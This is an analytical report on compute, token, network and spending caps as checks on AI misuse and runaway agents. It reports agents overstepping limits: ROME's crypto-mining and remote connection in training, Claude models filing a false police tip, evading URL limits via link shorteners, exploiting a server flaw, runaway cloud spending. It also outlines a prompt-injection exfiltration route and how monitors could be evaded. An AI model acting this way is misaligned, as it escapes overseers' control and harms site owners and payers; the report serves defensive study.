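In the RAND study *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated how much run-time compute criminals and propagandists would need. Puri took real cases of four kinds of harm, broke each into the text, images and sound an AI model would have to generate, and measured the compute needed to generate such content on an Nvidia V100 chip.

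| Campaign | Real case | What Puri simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens, over 15–30 days |
| Phishing | Fraudulent emails that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens and two images, over 15–30 days |
| Voice cloning | Phone scams that imitate a relative | One spoken reply, within 1–2 seconds |
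| Deepfakes | DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images | 75,000–150,000 images, over 50–100 days |

Puri ran Monte Carlo simulations because nobody knows exactly how large a model or how long an email an attacker would need. Each run picked the unknown values at random from plausible ranges, such as 2 billion to 30 billion parameters for the language model, and calculated the compute. Puri took the middle 95% of the results and widened that range tenfold at each end. Raising the upper limit allows for work the simulations left out, such as researching the victims, and reducing the lower limit allows for more efficient software.

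Ten V100 chips would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri notes that someone could buy all ten on eBay for a few thousand dollars, and that a single chip would cover most of the estimated range for each campaign.

A rough calculation shows why the requirements are so low. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. With the largest values in Puri's ranges, the disinformation campaign needs

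100,000 posts × 100 tokens × 2 × 30 billion = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

An A100 chip at full speed would take about half an hour to do this. The EU's training compute threshold is about 17 million times this amount of compute.

Puri then asked whether regulators could simply lower the limits, and estimated the compute that five legitimate jobs need.

| Legitimate job | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
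| Transcribing eight hours of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10–100 |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for eight hours | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1,000,000 |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 1,000,000–10,000,000 |

According to Puri, each of these five jobs needs more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. If so, any cap low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop all five jobs.

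The figures don't fully support this. The same rough calculation, before Puri's tenfold widening, puts the two text campaigns at between about 1,000 trillion operations (the smallest phishing campaign) and 750,000 trillion (the largest). A cap just under 1,000 trillion would stop both, along with the autonomous car, the protein study and the recommendation engine, but it would allow the call centre and, on Puri's figures, the email filter. The email estimate seems to contain an arithmetic error, since 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each make 10 million tokens, not Puri's 800,000. With the right number, email screening needs about 10,000 trillion operations, so the cap would stop it too.

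Puri's practical conclusion therefore holds for most of the five jobs, but not all. If a regulator set the cap this low, it would stop a few thousand emails but also shut down protein research.

Token budgets for agents have the same problem. The largest phishing campaign in the simulation targets 25,000 people. Its emails contain 12.5 million tokens, and a 150-token prompt for each one brings the total to about 16 million. An average SWE-Marathon run uses 27.2 million tokens, so a budget that allows such long software jobs also allows the whole campaign. A limit on the number of emails would separate the two activities much better, because fixing software rarely requires emailing so many people.

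Puri's study simulates only the production of harmful material, not its effects, and it is uncertain whether the Brexit accounts changed any votes. It covers people who misuse models, not agents that cause harm on their own. Puri also assumes that attackers would use models of no more than 30 billion parameters, but concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out the campaigns. A model ten times larger would need about ten times the compute to generate text, though this would still be tiny by AI companies' standards.

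The phishing simulation also assumes the attackers already control the company email accounts they need. Getting those accounts may be the hard part of the crime, and measuring compute would give little information about it.

Puri accepts that compute limits can restrain some harms. A larger automated drone swarm or mass surveillance system does more damage and takes more compute to run, so a cap could limit the scale of the harm even if it couldn't stop someone from running a small one. But somebody who uses AI to design a deadly pathogen might need very little compute to cause a catastrophe.

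### Success rises with the token allowance

A larger token allowance can make an agent more dangerous without any change to its model. An agent with more tokens can reason for longer, check its work and try again after a failure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites such methods as a gap in laws that count only training compute, and Hooker makes the same criticism.

Repeated attempts are the easiest case to analyse. Suppose an agent is trying to break into a computer system, each attempt uses t tokens, and each succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success with N tokens is

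P(N) = 1 − (1 − p)^(N/t).

If each attempt uses a million tokens and has a 2% chance of success, an agent succeeds at least once 18% of the time with 10 million tokens, 64% with 50 million and 87% with 100 million. The success rate rises quickly at first and levels off as it approaches 100%.

Real curves can have other shapes. If half of the target systems have no weakness the agent can find, its success rate levels off at 50% however many tokens it uses. If the agent learns from its failures, the curve rises faster than the formula predicts. Extra attempts help most when the agent can tell whether it has succeeded. It can easily recognise a break-in, but if it writes ten different forecasts, it may not know which is right.

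In this example, capping the agent at 10 million tokens instead of 100 million reduces the chance of a break-in from 87% to 18%. If a break-in costs the company $100,000, the expected loss falls from about $87,000 to $18,000. But the worst case is still a $100,000 loss, because the first attempt may succeed.

The benefit also disappears if the attacker can start ten sessions with 10 million tokens each, since together they give the attacker the same 87% chance as one long session. The company would need to apply the cap to the total tokens used by everything a user or task starts over a period, including additional agents.

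Legitimate work benefits from more tokens for the same reasons. An agent fixing a difficult bug also tries a change, runs a test and tries again, so a cap that limits an attacker to a few attempts also limits the developer's agent.

### Unusual token use as an alarm

A company could do better by comparing each session with similar ones instead of using one limit for all sessions. If small bug fixes typically take 200,000 tokens, a fix that has used two million is worth reviewing.

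This alarm's false positive rate depends on how much token use varies between normal sessions. Suppose normal use follows a lognormal distribution, so that the logarithm of the token count follows a bell curve. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of two, only about 0.05% of normal sessions use more than ten times the median. If it corresponds to a factor of three, about 1.8% do. A million normal sessions would produce roughly 450 false alarms in the first case and 18,000 in the second. A company would need to measure this spread for each kind of task, and again whenever it changed the model or the instructions.

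A session that has used ten times the normal amount of compute may still be harmless. The code might be unusually messy, or the developer might have added three requests halfway through. A reviewer has to read the agent's actions to find out whether they were harmful.

An attacker needs very few tokens to copy a password, so an alarm for high token use will miss the theft. It is better suited to long break-ins with many failed attempts. Its detection rate therefore depends on the kind of harm, and an average over all harmful sessions could be badly misleading. If an alarm catches 90% of long break-ins but none of the quick thefts, its overall detection rate is 81% when nine in ten harmful sessions are long break-ins and 9% when only one in ten is.

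### When compute is what the thief wants

Compute use is much more closely linked to harm when the harm is the theft of compute itself. Cryptocurrency mining, for example, involves running calculations for a chance to earn digital coins. An attacker who hijacks an agent can make it mine on a server the company pays for. An agent might also start mining without an attacker, as an experimental agent called ROME did during training.

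The company's direct loss is roughly the processor hours the miner uses multiplied by the hourly price. Heim and Koessler assume a rental price of $1.80 per hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which they call optimistic. At that price, a miner that takes over eight chips for a week costs the company about $2,400. Capping the agent at 20 chip-hours limits the loss to $36, and halving the cap halves that limit.

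This works only if the cap covers every machine the agent can use. An agent with the company's cloud password could rent more servers outside the cap. The company also needs to meter processor time, because an agent can launch a mining program with very few tokens, and the program can then run for weeks without the agent's model generating any more.

Processor use can also be a good warning sign on some servers. While an agent fixes a date bug, its server spends much of its time waiting for the model's replies, so a processor that runs at full speed all night stands out. Servers that train AI models normally run near full speed, which makes cryptocurrency mining much harder to spot. An alarm's error rate on office servers would therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on a training cluster, even though the cluster's expensive chips are a more attractive target for mining.

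Miners can try to avoid an alarm by using less of the processor. However, a miner that uses only 10% of the eight chips steals about $240 a week instead of $2,400, so the alarm reduces the loss even though it never goes off. But a phisher who shortens the prompts to stay below a token limit can still send the same emails.

### A fixed cap loosens over time

Even a cap that works today becomes weaker as a given ability takes less compute or money. In Puri's analysis of benchmark results for more than 5,000 openly available language models, the model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, so practical ability may have improved less. Prices for closed models have also fallen. According to Puri, GPT-4.1 performs similarly to the original GPT-4 on many benchmarks at about one-fifteenth of the price. It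 came out roughly two years later, so the price fell about fourfold a year.

Suppose costs fall by a factor of r each year and a company leaves its cap at B dollars. After t years, the cap buys what B × rᵗ dollars would have bought at the start. The table shows how much a $20 cap buys if r is 5 or 10.

| Years after setting the cap | Original cost of what $20 now buys, if costs fall 5 times a year | If costs fall 10 times a year |
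|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $200 |
| 2 | $500 | $2,000 |
| 3 | $2,500 | $20,000 |

To keep the cap equally strict, the company would have to halve it about every five months at the slower rate, or every three and a half months at the faster one, so annual reviews would be too infrequent.

An agent under a fixed spending cap can become much more dangerous as the price of each attempt falls. If $20 pays for ten attempts at the break-in described above, the agent has an 18% chance of success. If the same $20 pays for 50 to 100 attempts a year later, the chance rises to between 64% and 87%.

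If a provider charges less per token, a dollar cap loosens, but a cap of ten million tokens stays just as strict. A token cap does loosen when a new model gets more done with each token. In the break-in example, a model that needed 200,000 tokens per attempt instead of a million would get 50 attempts from the same ten million tokens. Processor-time caps loosen as chips get faster, even if the model stays the same.

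The company can lower its caps without blocking the work it did before, because bug fixes get cheaper along with break-ins. If a fix that used to cost $10 now costs $2, a $4 cap covers two fixes, just as the old $20 cap did. But companies often give their agents larger jobs when prices fall. An agent that used to fix one bug may now rewrite the whole booking program, and its developer will ask for the $20 cap back.

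## Does outgoing network traffic predict harm?

Outgoing traffic is more closely linked to theft than computation is. An attacker who hijacks an agent can make it copy a password using very few tokens, but the password is of little use to an outsider until it leaves the company's network. The same is true of customer records, source code and AI models. The strength of the link depends on the size of the stolen data and where the agent sends it.

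### Amounts and destinations

Computers send data over a network in packets, each with a header that gives its size and destination address. A gateway can use these headers to measure how many bytes an agent sends, how fast it sends them, how many connections it opens and which addresses it contacts. Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its header, so the gateway can measure all of this without reading the data.

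Different harms show up in different measurements. Copying a large database sends many bytes through a few connections. A program that scans a network for vulnerable machines may open thousands of connections but send little data through each. Leaking a password might take one connection and a few dozen bytes, so only the destination would look unusual.

A volume limit restricts how much data an agent can send, while an allowlist restricts where it can send it. The agent that fixes the date bug sends only short requests for packages and a four-line code change, so a cap of 10 megabytes would never interrupt it. But 10 megabytes is enough to leak 312,500 encryption keys of 32 bytes each. If the allowlist contains only the package index and the code host, the agent can't send even one key directly to an attacker's server, but it could still upload the company's whole codebase to a public page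 on the code host.

### Stealing a model takes time

The best case for a volume limit is the theft of a model's weights, which is another name for its parameters. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. At a rate of r bytes per second, a file of S bytes takes

t = S / r

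seconds to leave. If a company caps its outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, stealing the terabyte takes a million seconds.

| Stolen data | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| One encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.00003 seconds |
| 100,000 customer records of 200 bytes | 20 megabytes | 20 seconds |
| A large company's source code | 500 megabytes | 8 minutes |
| Weights of a 500-billion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |

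The cap on outgoing traffic helps protect model weights because a small part of a model is nearly useless. A leak does almost no harm until most of the file has left, so the company has time to notice. It doesn't have that time with keys and customer records, because even a small amount of that data can do harm.

However, a thief who stores each weight in half a byte loses some quality but shrinks the file to 250 gigabytes, which the thief can send in 2.9 days. The cap must also apply to the combined traffic from every exit from the network. If the company has ten gateways that each allow one megabyte per second, a thief who uses all of them can take the full terabyte in 28 hours.

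A rate cap only delays theft. One megabyte per second adds up to 31.5 terabytes a year, so the company has to discover the theft while it is going on. To have D seconds to discover a theft of S bytes, the company must set a cap of r ≤ S / D bytes per second. If it wants 30 days to discover a 250-gigabyte theft, the cap can be at most about 96 kilobytes per second.

A large AI provider couldn't apply that cap to all its traffic. If its models generate a trillion tokens a day for customers, at roughly four bytes per token, the replies alone come to four terabytes a day. The servers that generate the replies also hold the weights, so the provider can't simply exempt them. It could compare the bytes leaving each server with the number of tokens generated there and investigate any large surplus.

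### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

When Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls," which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing the weights, security systems can block the traffic. The controls are part of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, whose security measures are mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

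Anthropic said its limits on the rate of outgoing network traffic make the large size of model weights an obstacle to stealing them. It expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. Anthropic's announcement gives no error rates. It also omits the current limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Introducing the limits had a side benefit, according to Anthropic, because it forced the company to find out what data was leaving its internal systems.

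Anthropic has since put more emphasis on where traffic goes. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it reported that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. It had also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. The post doesn't mention bandwidth limits, which complement a default block by slowing any theft through the connections that the block still allows.

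### How slow can a thief go?

A patient thief can stay below a cap on outgoing data and try to hide in normal traffic. Suppose a cluster sends out an average of 50 gigabytes a day. A cap of one megabyte per second allows 86.4 gigabytes a day, which leaves the thief about 36. Stealing a terabyte would then take at least 27 days.

The company adds an alarm at 80 gigabytes a day, three standard deviations above the average. The alarm has a 0.135% chance of going off on an ordinary day, which works out to about one false alarm every two years. The next table compares the chance of at least one alarm during a theft with the chance of at least one false alarm in a period of the same length without a theft.

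| Length of theft | Extra traffic per day | Chance of an alarm during the theft | Chance without a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 20 gigabytes | 99.98% | 6.5% |
| 200 days | 5 gigabytes | 71% | 24% |
| 1,000 days | 1 gigabyte | 85% | 74% |

The alarm works very well against the 50-day theft. Over 1,000 days it is likely to go off whether or not anyone is stealing anything, so it provides little evidence. The company could do better by adding up the traffic over the whole period. Random variation in a total over n days grows only with √n, so a theft of S bytes stands out by

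S / (σ√n)

standard deviations, where σ is the daily standard deviation. The 200-day theft stands out by about seven, although it adds only half a standard deviation on any one day. But if the cluster's normal traffic grew by 10%, that would also add 5 gigabytes a day, and the total alone couldn't distinguish growth from theft.

The method can't detect thefts of small amounts of data. Stealing the 20 megabytes of customer records adds 0.002 standard deviations to one day's traffic, so the alarm is barely more likely to go off that day than on any other. Lowering the threshold would only produce more false alarms.

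Monitoring more machines also produces more false alarms. With 1,000 clusters like this one, the company would get more than one a day, which is acceptable if each alarm prompts a quick check but not if it triggers an automatic shutdown.

### The firewall alerts that exposed ROME

Network traffic was a useful warning sign in one incident during the training of an AI agent, although the amount of traffic doesn't seem to have been what revealed the agent's behaviour. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the ROME model by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the incident. The team trained ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. ROME practised in sandboxes, where it could run code and use other tools.

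Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some were attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security fault, such as a misconfigured firewall rule or an outside break-in, but the violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern in their timing.

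The team then compared the alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs for those episodes showed the agent starting the actions that produced the traffic. Neither the prompts nor the tasks called for those actions.

The agent diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. In another instance, it opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address, which could have weakened the team's control of the system. The team interprets both as side effects of reinforcement learning.

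The firewall detected breaches of its rules and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. A byte counter would probably have been much less useful, because a miner exchanges only short messages with the outside world. Mining mainly uses processor time, which doesn't appear in network traffic.

The alerts also didn't show that the agent was the cause. The team needed the training logs for that, and someone looking only at the network might have kept searching for an outside attacker. The firewall may have blocked some of the other attempts, but at most it flagged the mining and the remote connection without preventing them.

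This is decent evidence that unusual traffic can reveal a misbehaving agent, but it doesn't show how reliably. The team's account of the incident doesn't include alert counts, traffic volumes or error rates. It is also unclear whether the firewall flagged the remote connection or the team found it later in the logs. An agent that did something harmful through an approved connection might never have triggered an alert.

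In response, the team built training tasks with security traps, such as malicious files in a code repository, and paired them with examples of safe behaviour. This training might make violations rarer, but a company would still need the firewall to find out whether it had worked.

### A false police tip of 200 bytes

In another incident, on 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The agent's traffic was unremarkable, and the problem was the content of the tip. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, along with several other cases involving government websites.

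The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits fake murder tip*. One page described a homicide and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page didn't describe a suspect. Claude's instructions prohibited actions such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

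The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic judged in its report that the cases it had found so far "had minimal real-world impact" (quoted in Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*).

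That is a fair description of this tip, but only because a spam filter caught it. A more plausible message of the same length could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The text is about 200 bytes, and the terabyte of weights is five billion times larger.

None of the gateway's four measurements would have distinguished this session from a harmless one. The agent's job was to visit random websites, so connecting to a new address was normal, as was sending a few hundred bytes. To recognise the problem, somebody had to read what the agent wrote and know that it hadn't seen anyone near that street.

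In a separate evaluation, an unreleased Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form instead. A rule limiting which sites the model could reach would have helped, since the evaluation needed only the practice copy.

Anthropic found these cases by reviewing transcripts, not network traffic. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the review began in July, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Reading transcripts can reveal a false statement that a traffic meter would not detect, but in the police case the review came too late to stop anything.

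### Why defenders prefer to restrict destinations

Defenders can reasonably reply that they never meant to rely on traffic volume. An allowlist protects a 32-byte key as well as it protects a terabyte of data, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how many bytes are suspicious.

Willison, in *Claude API*, describes Anthropic's web fetch tool, which lets Claude read web pages. In a common kind of prompt injection, an attacker writes text instructing an agent to collect private data and request a web address that contains it. The request looks like ordinary browsing, but the attacker's server receives the data as part of the address. Anthropic's tool refuses addresses that Claude has made up, which blocks this route without counting bytes. It does accept addresses from users' messages, which Willison considers a weakness because developers often paste untrusted text into those messages.

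A size limit can work as designed and still be bypassed. Some of Anthropic's fetch tools restrict the length of web addresses, partly to block injection attacks. Search Engine Journal reports that several Claude models got around this limit by using free link-shortening services. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Blocking the link-shortening services would have prevented this particular workaround.

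A destination rule is also a good basis for an alarm when an agent should have no outside contact, because normal traffic is zero and any connection is abnormal. Anthropic now recommends that outside organisations run cybersecurity evaluations in sandboxes that can connect only to the model's own interface, and asks them to check this before every evaluation. In Anthropic's own evaluations, if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

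The company introduced these measures after finding it had relied largely on one layer of protection. In several evaluations, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports the scale of the search that found the four cases in which models gained unauthorised access. One case dated from January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

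A monitor that wrongly flagged just one harmless transcript in a million would still produce about 481 false alarms in a search of that size. A gateway outside the sandbox could have recorded the first unexpected connection immediately, but it would have needed its own list of permitted destinations. If it had used the faulty configuration, it would have treated the connection as normal.

Even a correct allowlist doesn't control what an agent does at a permitted destination. For example, a code host stores both the company's private projects and public projects that anyone can read. If the allowlist permits the whole site, the agent can send data to either. To prevent this, the company would have to permit uploads only to its own projects, which requires a gateway that parses requests to the code host as well as checking its address. The company would also have to update these rules as the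 service changes.

Goodhart's law applies to alarms based on where traffic goes as much as to alarms based on its volume. Anthropic modified the training version of its classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade monitoring. Without such a change, a model might learn to send data through approved services.

### Agents that need the open web

An allowlist barely hinders an agent that fixes bugs, because a developer can name the few sites it needs. An agent that researches a medical question or compares prices may need hundreds of sites that nobody can list in advance. Refusing every unfamiliar address would make that agent nearly useless, and asking a person to approve each one would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

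In response to the October cases, Anthropic stopped running some evaluations that used public websites, moved others offline and rebuilt others so that they no longer reach live sites. It also heavily restricted its web fetch tool and extended an internet cutoff to all internal evaluations. These changes protect outside websites, but an offline copy can't fully test how an agent behaves on the live web, where pages change and forms fail to load.

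A company could instead let an agent read any site but submit forms only on approved ones. Browsers usually send different types of request for reading and submitting, so a gateway that can decrypt the traffic can often tell them apart. This rule would probably have stopped the police tip without preventing Claude from reading the page. It is less useful against leaks, because the attack Willison describes needs only a request to read a page.

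Reading can also break a site's rules. In the same set of disclosures, Claude Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency's website without paying the required fee. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a flaw in a university's public analysis tool and used it to run commands on the server. A rule that distinguishes fetching from submitting wouldn't reliably prevent either incident.

A better way to prevent leaks is to separate web access from confidential data. One agent can browse freely on a machine that holds no passwords or customer data, while a second agent handles the private files without internet access. The second agent can receive the first one's findings but can't send anything back. If a malicious web page hijacks the first agent, that agent has nothing confidential to leak.

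This doesn't stop the browsing agent from submitting false information to other people's websites, so it still needs the restriction on forms. That restriction is easy to accept for research but not for booking travel, where the agent has to submit a form, usually with a name and a payment card. The company would have to choose the booking sites in advance or have someone check each form before the agent sends it.

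## Do spending limits bound the damage?

An agent that books travel needs a way to pay, so it can lose its owner's money. The simplest protection is a prepaid balance. If the owner puts $200 on a card that can't go overdrawn, and gives the agent no other way to pay, the most the agent can lose is $200, whether it makes a mistake, gets stuck in a loop or follows an attacker's instructions. The bound is exact because the limit and the harm are both measured in money. When the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched a trading service for agents in June 2026, it compared a limited agent account to a gift card.

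Most cloud providers bill customers after use, so there is no prepaid balance to run out, and any limit depends on the provider's software and terms. *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026) reports that Isuru Fonseka, a developer in Sydney, believed he had a $250 cap on his Google account but woke up to charges of roughly 17,000 Australian dollars after someone compromised it. Google's automated systems had moved his account to a higher billing tier because of its history. These upgrades raised some customers' limits to as much as $100,000 without their explicit consent. Google refunded him, but a limit that the provider can raise without asking does little to bound the damage.

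### Three overruns

In May 2026 an AI agent asked to join DN42, a hobby network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. Its user wanted an index of the network. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, reports that the user shut the agent down after 24 hours and received an Amazon cloud bill for $6,531.30. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, the agent rented five large servers for a job that a $10-a-month server could have done. When the setup failed, the agent kept rerunning it, and each attempt started duplicate servers. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Cross mistakes Lan Tian, a DN42 member, for the agent's owner, so the technical details deserve some caution.

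The agent spent about $272 an hour. An alarm based on Amazon's billing data would have been useless, because cloud bills lag roughly a day behind spending, according to Wiggers, in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. Suppose the user wanted to lose no more than $1,000. The reactor formula for a trip limit, without the allowance for instrument error, gives

T ≤ L − vt = 1,000 − 272 × 24 ≈ −$5,500.

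A negative trip limit means that the alarm would have had to go off before the agent spent anything.

A cap could have worked at the point where the agent asked Amazon for servers. A gateway could multiply each server's hourly price by the longest time it might run, and refuse the request if the total exceeded the remaining budget. It has to reserve money for the full running time because rented servers keep adding charges after the agent stops, so anyone who shuts down a runaway agent also has to shut down its servers.

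A financial-services company lost money much faster. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays the case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An agent was correcting anomalies in the company's accounts when a formatting tool failed on a corrupted entry. The agent kept trying to fix the entry, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, which cost about $50,000 in total.

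The agent's calls averaged about $3.33 each, at more than four per second. A $500 cap, checked before each call, would have stopped the agent after 150 calls, or about 36 seconds at an even pace. Churchill recommends combining such a cap with a limit on the rate of calls. But the agent could also write to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions. The cap would have shortened the disruption but not limited what the agent could do to the databases in those 36 seconds.

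Amazon's own overrun was larger and slower. The company used Anthropic's Claude to match author records with product listings on its store. The project cost $1.8 million and failed, and nobody noticed for five months that it was over budget, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*. The Financial Times first reported the case, which Amazon's engineers had discussed at an internal meeting. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* describes the overrun as an 860% increase over the allocated budget, so the budget must have been about

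$1.8 million / 9.6 = $187,500.

If Amazon had blocked further model calls once the project's spending reached that figure, it would have saved about $1.6 million. If the project spent at a steady rate, the cap would have taken effect after about 16 days.

An alarm for fast spending would probably have missed this. Spread over five months, $1.8 million comes to about $500 an hour, which is very little for a company with quarterly revenue above $180 billion. Amazon needed a limit on the project's total spending, while the accounting agent needed one that could take effect within seconds.

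Amazon had smaller overruns too. Jacobs reports in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* that a tool meant to speed up deliveries ran up $134,000 in extra costs, and that nobody caught the problem for more than two weeks. Amazon called the cases small and isolated, but its engineers are now working on automatic limits.

All three cases support caps as a way to protect the owner's money. They provide much less evidence of how often a budget alarm would be wrong, because they were in the news for going badly. Plenty of useful projects also go over budget, and a hard cap would stop those as well.

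### Why stockbrokers limit exposure

Stockbrokers have dealt with a harder version of this problem for years, because a trading program can lose far more than it pays in fees. Suppose a program buys $10 million of shares and pays $1,000 in fees. If the shares fall by 5%, the firm loses $500,000, which is 500 times the fees. A limit on fees would barely reduce this risk. The firm needs to limit its exposure instead, meaning the value of the shares that it holds, owes or has offered to trade.

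US rule 15c3-5 does this for brokers and dealers that can send orders to a stock exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires them to set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and to reject any order that would exceed them. If E is the firm's current exposure, v the value of a new order and C the threshold, the firm's software should accept the order only if

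E + v ≤ C.

The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates or orders with an implausible price or size. With limited exceptions, it must control these checks itself rather than leave them to a customer.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted the rule in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* explains why the check has to come before the trade. A faulty program might place 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm took two minutes to notice, the program would have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

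The rule limits exposure, which is not quite the same as limiting loss. A firm that buys $10 million of shares can lose at most $10 million, because a share price can't fall below zero. But a firm can sell shares short, which means selling shares it doesn't own and buying them later. If the price rises in the meantime, the firm loses money, and there is no limit to how far a price can rise. Prices rarely move far in a few minutes, though, so a limit on exposure is still a good way to limit losses from a faulty program. The rule also leaves each firm to choose a suitable threshold.

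### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule was already in force when the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) reports that Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth, which still held an old program. That program had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. Knight had since moved the counter to another part of the software, so the old program no longer stopped when an order was filled.

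That morning, 212 customer orders triggered the faulty program. It made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. These left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program on those servers too.

Knight had a limit that could have prevented nearly all of the loss. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Staff had to watch a monitoring tool instead. The tool didn't display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

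Knight's total exposure, counting both the shares it bought and the shares it sold short, was $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At that pace, the program passed the $2 million limit in about a second, too quickly for anyone watching a screen to stop it. Knight lost about 7% of its total exposure. If a working cap had held exposure to $2 million, a 7% loss would have been about $140,000.

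The protection a spending limit gives depends on how the firm adds up its exposure. If Knight had subtracted the shares it sold short from the shares it bought, it would have calculated an exposure of only $350 million, less than it lost. The two sides don't cancel out, because the shares a firm holds can fall while the shares it has sold short rise. Some of Knight's trading groups also had limits that didn't count orders the market hadn't filled yet. A group with a $2 million limit that holds $1.9 million of shares and has $600,000 of orders waiting could end up holding $2.5 million.

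Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges in the first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight's trades also affected other traders, giving some worse prices and others better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. A cap on Knight's exposure would have limited these effects, since Knight could move prices only by trading, and each trade added to its exposure. A financial limit works well in a case like this, because the firm can't hurt outsiders without using up its own allowance.

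### Coinbase's Agent Controls

On 11 November 2026, Coinbase announced Agent Controls, a similar set of limits for customers who let an AI agent trade on their accounts (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades*, 2026). The limits run on Coinbase's servers, and customers change them through their own login, so the agent can't raise them. The table lists the controls alongside the exceptions in Coinbase's documentation.

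| Control | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per trade | Any order above a set value, such as $100 | Many smaller orders, fees, and orders that cost more than Coinbase estimated |
| 24-hour volume limit | Any order that would take the past day's total above a set value | Losses that build up over many days, and transfers between the customer's own portfolios |
| Auto-stop | New trades after the portfolio has lost a set percentage, such as 5% | Further losses on what the portfolio already holds |

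The limit per trade does little unless the customer also sets a daily limit, because an agent could place a thousand orders of $100 each. A daily limit of $1,000 still allows $30,000 of trades over 30 days. Customers who set neither have no cap on orders.

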